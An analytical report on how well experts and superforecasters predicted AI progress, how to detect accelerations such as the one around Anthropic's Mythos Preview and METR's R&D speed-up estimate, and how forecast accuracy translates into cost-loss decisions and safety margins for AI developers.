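The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's experts expected models to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's article, the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth about 7 percentage points and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one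 each but three between them, so combining several models would already have scored 20%, above the experts' forecast for 2026.

LEAP participants also forecast the 80% time horizon, for which the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the survey closed. That result exceeded the public's median forecast for December and came close to the other two groups' medians.

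On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because progress might recently have sped up. By early March, with ten months of the year left, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, half the median.

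That measurement was very imprecise, so Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from detailed specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December, which requires a doubling about every 100 days. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. But Naam's benchmark-based estimate for September was 26.7 hours at 80% success, and the horizon at 50% success is longer, so the January median forecast was almost certainly too low.

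### The forecasts that were too fast

Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it predicted. Benchmark scores, AI's speed-up of software research, and OpenAI's valuation all lagged, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion.

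The 65% figure depends on averaging by category. When they weighted each prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The score for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the published graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a corrected central run of their model.

Later evidence raised the estimate to 75% in a preliminary July update, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave 70–90% in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that on one measure events were five months ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates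 into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had used a model that put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

The earlier grades still hold, because the November figure covers only one quantity at one company and is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The scenario was too fast on most of the things its writers could measure in 2025, but it may have underestimated the speed-up, which matters most to its ending. The writers chose 2027 as the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

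Kokotajlo and Lifland later moved those medians earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had expected AI to replace a leading company's software engineers by late 2029 and moved this to mid-2028 in April. By August his date was November 2027. Lifland's date moved from early 2032 to January 2030 over the same period.

Company leaders predicted advances too early more often than too late. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists failed predictions for 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (AI would write 90% of code), Elon Musk (AI would be smarter than any human) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (agents would join the workforce). The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Its verdicts also depend on how it interprets vague claims. It counts Altman's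 prediction as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own similar prediction, that AI agents would work more like employees in 2025, to be fairly accurate. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances leaders promise within six months take six to 18 months to arrive.

Their larger predictions, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts put 23% on a "rapid" scenario that resembles these claims. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the question asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. The 23% is therefore the experts' forecast of that share, not their probability of rapid progress.

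### Revenue, jobs and public opinion

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd considers them right so far. This was easy to get right because it predicted almost no change. They were less accurate about AI companies' revenue. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

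These forecasters overestimated some technology-related changes, however. The AI Digest respondents expected three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. The XPT participants expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

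### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes the errors in his early forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line.

The first explanation fits the time-horizon forecasts well. On METR's first set of tasks, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. Starting from five hours in mid-January, these rates give 22 and 47 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours is close to the lower figure, and the higher figure is above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours. LEAP's experts were even more cautious. Their median forecast for the 80% horizon in December was 3.4 hours, which is what 1.5 hours in April would become if the horizon doubled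 every seven months, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report*.

An old trend is not enough to explain their caution about later dates, though. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, as in the same trend, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. These groups must have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that METR would measure it.

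The second explanation can be checked on LiveCodeBench Pro. The experts expected the score to rise from 7%, one problem in 15, to 14% in 2026. If the log-odds kept rising by the same amount each year, the score would reach about 81% by 2030. If the score kept rising by seven percentage points a year, it would reach 43%. The experts forecast 33%, so reading the scale as a straight line could account for most of the gap between 33% and 81%, with some expected slowdown accounting for the rest. But this mistake can't explain the errors on time horizons, which have no upper limit, or on the Millennium problems. Near the top of a scale, where each point takes more progress, the same mistake would make forecasts too high, which could be part of the reason forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified.

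It is harder to show that forecasters' ranges were too narrow, because a single surprise is little evidence about calibration. Outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. The LEAP panel as a whole provides better evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range was therefore only about 70% as wide (√0.49) as one that also accounted for the other experts' views.

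### Whether extrapolation would have done better

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either a program that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but showed no advantage over extending the trend. This evidence covers 38 questions on many subjects, and the simple programs did well partly because many quantities moved slowly and many unlikely events never happened.

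Predictions also differed on when AI would match the best human forecasters. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver guessed 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts. People who extended the trend on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, had long expected it in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on that benchmark.

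Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, because the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024 and the superforecasters could not discuss or update them as they normally would. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a separate test that did not rely on old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, although four of the professionals beat every individual system. Either way, the extended trend was much closer to the outcome than Silver's forecast.

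Forecasts extrapolated from AI benchmarks can depend heavily on the starting point. Around the time of the AI Digest survey, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. Extrapolating the year's progress in log-odds would have given a forecast for September 2026 of 89% when starting from 2%, but only 54% when starting from 24%. The actual score was 94%, so the higher forecast would have been nearly right, but a forecaster had no way of knowing in advance that o3's jump should be counted as part of the trend.

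Extending the recent trend in time horizons would clearly have been more accurate than the published judgments. Forecasters had no trend to extend for the Millennium problems, since AI had solved none of them.

### Many misses, few causes

Ten of the forecasts in the table were too slow, but the questions were not independent, so this is weaker evidence of a bias than it would otherwise be. Mathematics, competitive programming, hacking exercises and software tasks all have checkable answers, which suits reinforcement learning, so one development could have raised all these scores together. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten misses would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

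How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. At the end of 2025, the AI Digest respondents looked well calibrated on FrontierMath and RE-Bench and too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. The largest misses, on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems, came from progress in the following nine months. The apparent advantage of extrapolation over judgment also depends on the period. Forecasters who averaged the old trend with the new one did worse than those who extended the new one, because the new trend continued. If progress had returned to its earlier rate in 2026, the forecasters who averaged would have been closer.

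## When the rate of progress changes

Forecasters who extended the recent trend did well in 2026 because the trend continued. Their method fails when there is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress.

A trend break causes the most damaging forecasting errors because it makes every later forecast wrong in the same direction and by a growing amount. In the earlier example, a capability index rose 12 points a year, a threshold lay 9 points above the best model, and the 95% prediction interval extended about 8 points above and below the forecast. If progress doubles in speed, models reach the threshold in four and a half months instead of nine. But they pull away from the old trend line by only one point a month, so they stay inside the prediction interval for about eight months, by which time the best model is 7 points past the threshold.

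### Fitting two lines

To detect a break sooner, a forecaster can pick a date, the breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. Then

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means the rate of progress did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The forecaster repeats the calculation with other breakpoints because two lines always fit at least as well as one, and a bend will usually appear at some date by chance.

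The ratio is unstable when few models come after the breakpoint. If the later line starts on the old one and ends at a new model *x* points above it, then

slope ratio = 1 + *x* / (*m* × *t*)

where *m* is the old slope and *t* is the time since the breakpoint. Suppose a model scores 6 points above a line that rises 15 points a year. The ratio is 3.4 with a breakpoint two months earlier, 1.8 with one six months earlier and 1.4 with one a year earlier. A single model also can't show whether progress has sped up or capability has jumped once and will now rise at the old rate.

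In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test. It fitted straight lines, broken lines and curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. A line with an unnecessary breakpoint predicts this data poorly because the breakpoint fits noise. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models. This method can confirm a break only after several more AI models have been released.

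### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran the two-line test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. Anthropic then fitted lines only to those of its own models that set a new company record.

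The analysis used three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Much of this difference comes from spreading one model's high score over a longer or shorter period. A forecaster who extended the two post-break lines for a year would get predictions almost 39 points apart.

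Mythos Preview's score was also imprecise, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives a spread half as wide as drawing a new set of benchmarks each time would, so Anthropic's error bars, though large, may still be too narrow.

Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it is new. The check matters because Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would inflate the score of any model that does well on them. Anthropic did not publish the result, so outsiders can't tell how often the test gives a false alarm. The company reported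 that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the jump could instead reflect one noisy measurement, Anthropic catching up with competitors, or a one-off increase in training compute. Todd also notes that Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. A model can therefore look like a bigger leap on one index than on the other.

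Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line through the models up to Opus 4.6, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. The result for Opus 4.7 suggests that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, perhaps because it was a larger model. But Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and Anthropic's rule counts only models that set a record. Under this rule, a return to the old line after a big jump doesn't show up in the ratio until a later model beats the record.

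### Whether AI caused the bend

Under Anthropic's safety policy, it matters whether AI itself has doubled the pace of progress. The company concluded that it had not and gave four reasons.

The most direct evidence came from interviews in which staff responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This is plausible, because those models were weaker, and the speed-up that Epoch AI found shows that a new training method can change a trend. But Anthropic kept the details secret and conceded that this was the hardest of its reasons for outsiders to check.

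Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects the help its developers had while building it. If AI did contribute to Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models. This is correct, but it means that a trend test can't detect how much a model speeds up research until that model has helped to build a successor.

The remaining reasons concern how much Mythos Preview helped researchers. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It thought that doubling the rate would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

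*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate how much faster researchers' work must go to double overall AI progress, measured as growth in effective compute. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, speeding up the work alone by a factor of *L* speeds up improvement in methods by √*L*, so doubling overall progress takes an *L* of about 6 to 9.

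On these assumptions, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's 40-fold figure implies that researchers' work matters much less, so a fourfold uplift would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Both estimates are below 2, which supports the company's conclusion, but on Cotra's assumptions the threshold was much closer than Anthropic suggested.

The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A month after the system card appeared, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report for its small sample, its wording, and its use of questions that people find hard to answer accurately.

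Records of how much code engineers produce offer a partial check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than two if code quality has not changed, though Kwa's colleagues partly disagree. On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of two would make overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

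Anthropic investigated several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research discovery, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. These findings are good evidence that the model has not replaced leading researchers, but weak evidence against an overall speed-up, because many small time savings would not appear on a list of major discoveries. METR similarly objected that the previous risk report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

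Anthropic calls its four reasons independent, but the interviews, the survey and the follow-up on claims all rely on the judgment of its own staff. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By August, Anthropic's position had shifted. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report that month described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's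 July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. A small team worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, interviewed about 15 staff, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. With an old rate of 15 points a year, doubling the pace cuts the time to reach a threshold 15 points away from a year to six months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives four to nine months.

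The main published evidence is Anthropic's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

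The team had data on unreleased models, which outsiders lacked in April. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. That explanation is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. Estimates in Anthropic's system cards had also risen, from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for a Haiku model. But the jump may still explain part of the change. An online commenter in dprkay's Shortform (2026) refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well.

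| What happened | Time to gain 15 points, if the old rate was 15 a year |
|---|---|
| One jump, then the old rate | 12 months |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 7 months |
| No separate jump, 1.9 times the old rate | 6 months |

The difference between the last two rows is small, so a safety team mainly needs to know whether the slope changed at all.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since human discoveries may have started the acceleration and AI assistance may have sustained it later.

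Readers can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra notes that the removed evidence included METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. But METR warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public evidence for a faster pace is fairly good, but readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment about the cause.

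### No speed-up at Google

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the company's own research, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

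Google and Anthropic both had a model above the old line and at first attributed it to something other than AI assistance. One explanation was extra compute, which is measurable. A forecaster who knows how much was added can estimate how much of the jump it should have caused, and can expect no further gain unless compute keeps growing faster. The other explanation was an unspecified human discovery, which gives forecasters no such basis for a forecast.

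Both companies may be right about themselves, because they could differ in how they use AI and how much compute they have. But METR has not done a similar study inside Google, and "end-to-end" acceleration is a stricter test than progress on well-specified tasks.

### When models help to build models

If AI speeds up AI research, forecasters can no longer treat algorithmic progress as an input with its own steady growth rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models do more research work, adding to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. The growth of the efficiency factor *g* in effective compute then depends on capability, which is what the forecaster wants to predict.

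Suppose an index starts out rising 15 points a year, and the pace doubles with every 30 points gained.

| Points gained | Time at a constant pace | Time with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 90 | 6 years | 2.5 years |

After six months the two paths differ by less than one point, too little to detect. By the time a forecaster can tell them apart, most of the later dates have already moved by years.

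Feedback doesn't always produce this result, because further improvements also get harder to find. Suppose each 10-point gain multiplies research effort by 1.5 and makes the next gain 1.3 times as hard. Progress then speeds up by about 15% with each step. But if a shortage of compute for experiments means that effective effort grows only by the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22, progress slows by 6% with each step. Growth in hardware and staff would make progress faster in both cases. Cotra similarly argues that a research uplift large enough to double Anthropic's progress at first would not keep it doubled, so after several months of faster progress the company may need an uplift of about 10. Staff informally report about 12, although such reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier survey.

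Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that models have become much more useful for research. A doubling without faster growth in compute also counts against the view that compute strictly limits progress. A compute shortage could still slow progress later, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may work only in ever larger training runs. Part of the recent speed-up may have come from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from more research effort. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding.

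Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's estimate, but their forecasts of when AI would fully automate AI research still varied widely. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending staff reports of productivity gave mid-2028. A model with feedback gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November. The date moved later when they also required only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. METR's report influenced all these forecasts, so their rough agreement on 2027 does not independently confirm that date.

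### When inputs slow down

Progress can also slow down. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so it could grow faster than the total only for a while. If total compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement-learning compute tenfold, reinforcement learning's share doubles each year, rising from 5% to 80% in four years. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can hardly grow faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, used this argument to predict that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's study found the opposite at Anthropic up to October 2026, but this doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2027.

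Compute could also grow more slowly because of regulation, chip shortages or lack of money. Forecasters can adjust for this in a model of the inputs, but not in a trend over calendar time. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, time horizons double every 131 days, and each doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. The table shows what happens if compute growth falls to twofold a year.

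| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Doubling time | Growth in horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2× a year | 3× a year | 182 days | 16-fold |
| 2× a year | 1.7× a year | 262 days | 7-fold |

In the second row, researchers keep finding better methods as quickly as before. In the third, efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute, because researchers have less compute for experiments or because new methods depend on larger training runs. Past data can't show which is more realistic, because compute and efficiency have grown together for years.

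Extrapolating a trend can also misjudge the effect of a pause. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Simply shifting the trend line would predict a six-week delay in capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of inputs and feedback to estimate that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues during the pause.

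A repeated wait has a larger effect. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

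| Wait before each new model's use in research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, and slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

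These are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The speed-up implied by METR's report had a very low probability in the same project's model. If the model still underestimates how much new AI systems help researchers, it probably also underestimates the effect of making researchers wait for them.

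## How accurate a forecast must be to guide a safety decision

A developer can decide whether to act now without knowing exactly when a model will cross a threshold. How accurate the forecast must be depends on the drawbacks of acting, the harm it would prevent and how long it would take.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can pay a cost *C* for protection that prevents a loss *L* if a storm comes. If the chance of a storm is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*, so protection is worth buying when

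*p* > *C*/*L*

If protection costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, a developer should act when the probability of that loss is above 10%. In the earlier example of a threshold 9 points away, the chance of crossing it within six months was 7% if forecast errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, and 23% if they had one of 4. The developer should therefore wait in the first case and prepare in the second, even though the two forecasts predict the same score and differ only in their uncertainty.

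Waiting when the developer should prepare is a more expensive mistake than preparing when it should wait. If the true chance is 23% and the developer waits, its expected loss is 2.3 times the cost of preparing, which is 1.3 times that cost more than it would have spent by preparing. If the true chance is 7% and the developer prepares, it pays the full cost to avoid an expected loss of 0.7 times that cost, so it wastes only 0.3 times the cost.

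In AI safety *L* is hard to estimate, because a model that crosses a threshold makes harm more likely but not certain, and uncertainty about the harm can matter more than uncertainty about the model's score. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion, and a model without them has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The safeguards then avert $10 billion on average, so the ratio is 10%. If the chance of damage is only 1%, the ratio is 50%, and even the 23% forecast is too low to justify the safeguards. If the chance is 20%, the ratio is 2.5%, and the 7% forecast is high enough.

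Developers don't publish the ratio they use. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk.

The share of correct predictions is a poor guide to whether a forecast is good enough to inform a safety decision. Suppose one in five new models crosses some threshold, preparing for a crossing means a loss of 1 unit, and a crossing without preparation means a loss of 10.

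| Method | Crossings it catches | Safe models that trigger an alarm | Correct calls | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Cautious forecast | 90% | 30% | 74% | 0.62 |
| Always prepare | 100% | 100% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Strict forecast | 50% | 2% | 88% | 1.12 |
| Never prepare | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.00 |

The strict forecast is right more often than the cautious one, but the developer would do better to always prepare than to follow it. Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value on a scale where 0 is the value of always acting or never acting, whichever is better, and 1 is the value of a perfect forecast. The cautious forecast scores 0.48, and the strict one scores below 0.

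For rare events, false alarms become the main problem. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that warnings reduce the average loss, compared with never acting, only if

*H*/*F* > (*r*/(1 − *r*)) × ((1 − *s*)/*s*)

*H* is the share of real events that the system catches, *F* is the share of non-events that trigger a false alarm, *r* is the cost-loss ratio and *s* is how often the event happens. If *r* is one tenth and the event happens once in 30 cases, *H* must be at least 3.2 times *F*. If the event happens once in 1,000 cases, *H* must be at least 111 times *F*, so a system that catches 90% of events can raise false alarms in at most 0.8% of the other cases.

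That condition concerns the average loss. Someone who mainly fears a very large loss should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's example of a hazard such as freezing weather, the average loss is lowest when the system issues warnings on 8% of safe days, and it then catches about half of the dangerous days. Extreme losses are lowest when it issues warnings on 23% of safe days, and it then catches about three-quarters of the dangerous days. However, people may stop responding to warnings that often prove false. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that this can make it better to set the warning threshold above the cost-loss ratio. Safety teams have to consider both effects, since a company may stop preparing after repeated false alarms.

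### The safety margin

The same reasoning shows how far below a threshold a developer should start preparing. Suppose capability rises by *v* points a year, safeguards take *T* years to build, and a forecast made *T* years ahead has errors with standard deviation *σ*. A model that is *M* points below the threshold today will have a successor about *M* − *vT* points below it when the safeguards are ready. To keep the chance of an early crossing below a chosen level, that remaining distance must be some multiple *z* of the standard deviation:

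*M* = *vT* + *zσ*

For 95% assurance, *z* is 1.64. The table uses six months of preparation.

| Pace of progress | *σ* | Safety margin | Average warning | Safeguards ready before they are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 2 | 6 + 3.3 = 9.3 points | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 12 points a year | 4 | 6 + 6.6 = 12.6 points | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 24 points a year | 2 | 12 + 3.3 = 15.3 points | 7.6 months | 1.6 months |

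Nearly all the alarms are false in the narrow sense that, by design, no model crosses the threshold during the six months of preparation 19 times out of 20. But if progress continues, the developer will need the safeguards anyway, so a false alarm usually just means paying for them early. If they cost $10 million a month to run, the less accurate forecast raises the average cost of being early from $33 million to $66 million. If a developer plans for doubled progress and it doesn't come, the safeguards will be 9.3 months early and cost $93 million. The whole investment is wasted only if progress stalls or the safeguards don't suit the model that eventually crosses the threshold.

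The opposite mistake is worse. If a developer uses the 9.3-point margin and progress becomes twice as fast, the chance of a crossing before the safeguards are ready rises from 5% to 91%. Even a one-in-ten chance of that speedup raises the required margin from 9.3 to about 12 points, almost as much as doubling the forecast's standard deviation does.

Requiring 95% assurance means acting at a probability of 5%, which suits a cost-loss ratio of one twentieth. At a ratio of one tenth, *z* falls to 1.28 and the margins in the first two rows become 8.6 and 11.1 points. A threshold 9 points away is outside the first margin and inside the second, so the decisions are the same as before, to wait in the first case and prepare in the second.

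Other delays and errors increase the required margin. If the developer tests only every three months, the best model may be 3 points closer to the threshold than the last result indicated. If better elicitation could add 2 points, the margin must include those too. With a standard deviation of 4, the total margin is 17.6 points, or almost a year and a half of warning.

A developer can shrink the margin without improving its forecasts by preparing faster. Cutting preparation from six months to three reduces the margin by 3 points, nearly as much as halving the standard deviation from 4 to 2. If the rate of progress doubles, the same cut reduces the margin by 6 points. A developer that has already designed and rehearsed its safeguards can therefore tolerate a much less accurate forecast.

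### Requirements for a sufficient forecasting model

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the pace of progress, the size of past errors, and the point on the index where the danger begins. A forecasting model would have to meet six requirements to provide all three.

| Requirement | How to check it | Met today? |
|---|---|---|
| A target tied to harm | A published estimate of the harm expected above the threshold | Roughly for cyberattacks, not for biology |
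| Inputs recorded for every model | Compute, data and training methods on file for each model in the fit | Possible inside companies, rarely outside them |
| A stable scale | The same old models rerun on every new version of the test | Partly |
| Tested coverage | The share of results inside their intervals, for forecasts made as far ahead as preparation takes | No |
| Allowance for elicitation and trend breaks | A stated adjustment for each, scored against later results | Seldom |
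| Forecasts registered before results | A dated record that the forecaster can't change | Sometimes, as with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 |

To tie a target to harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

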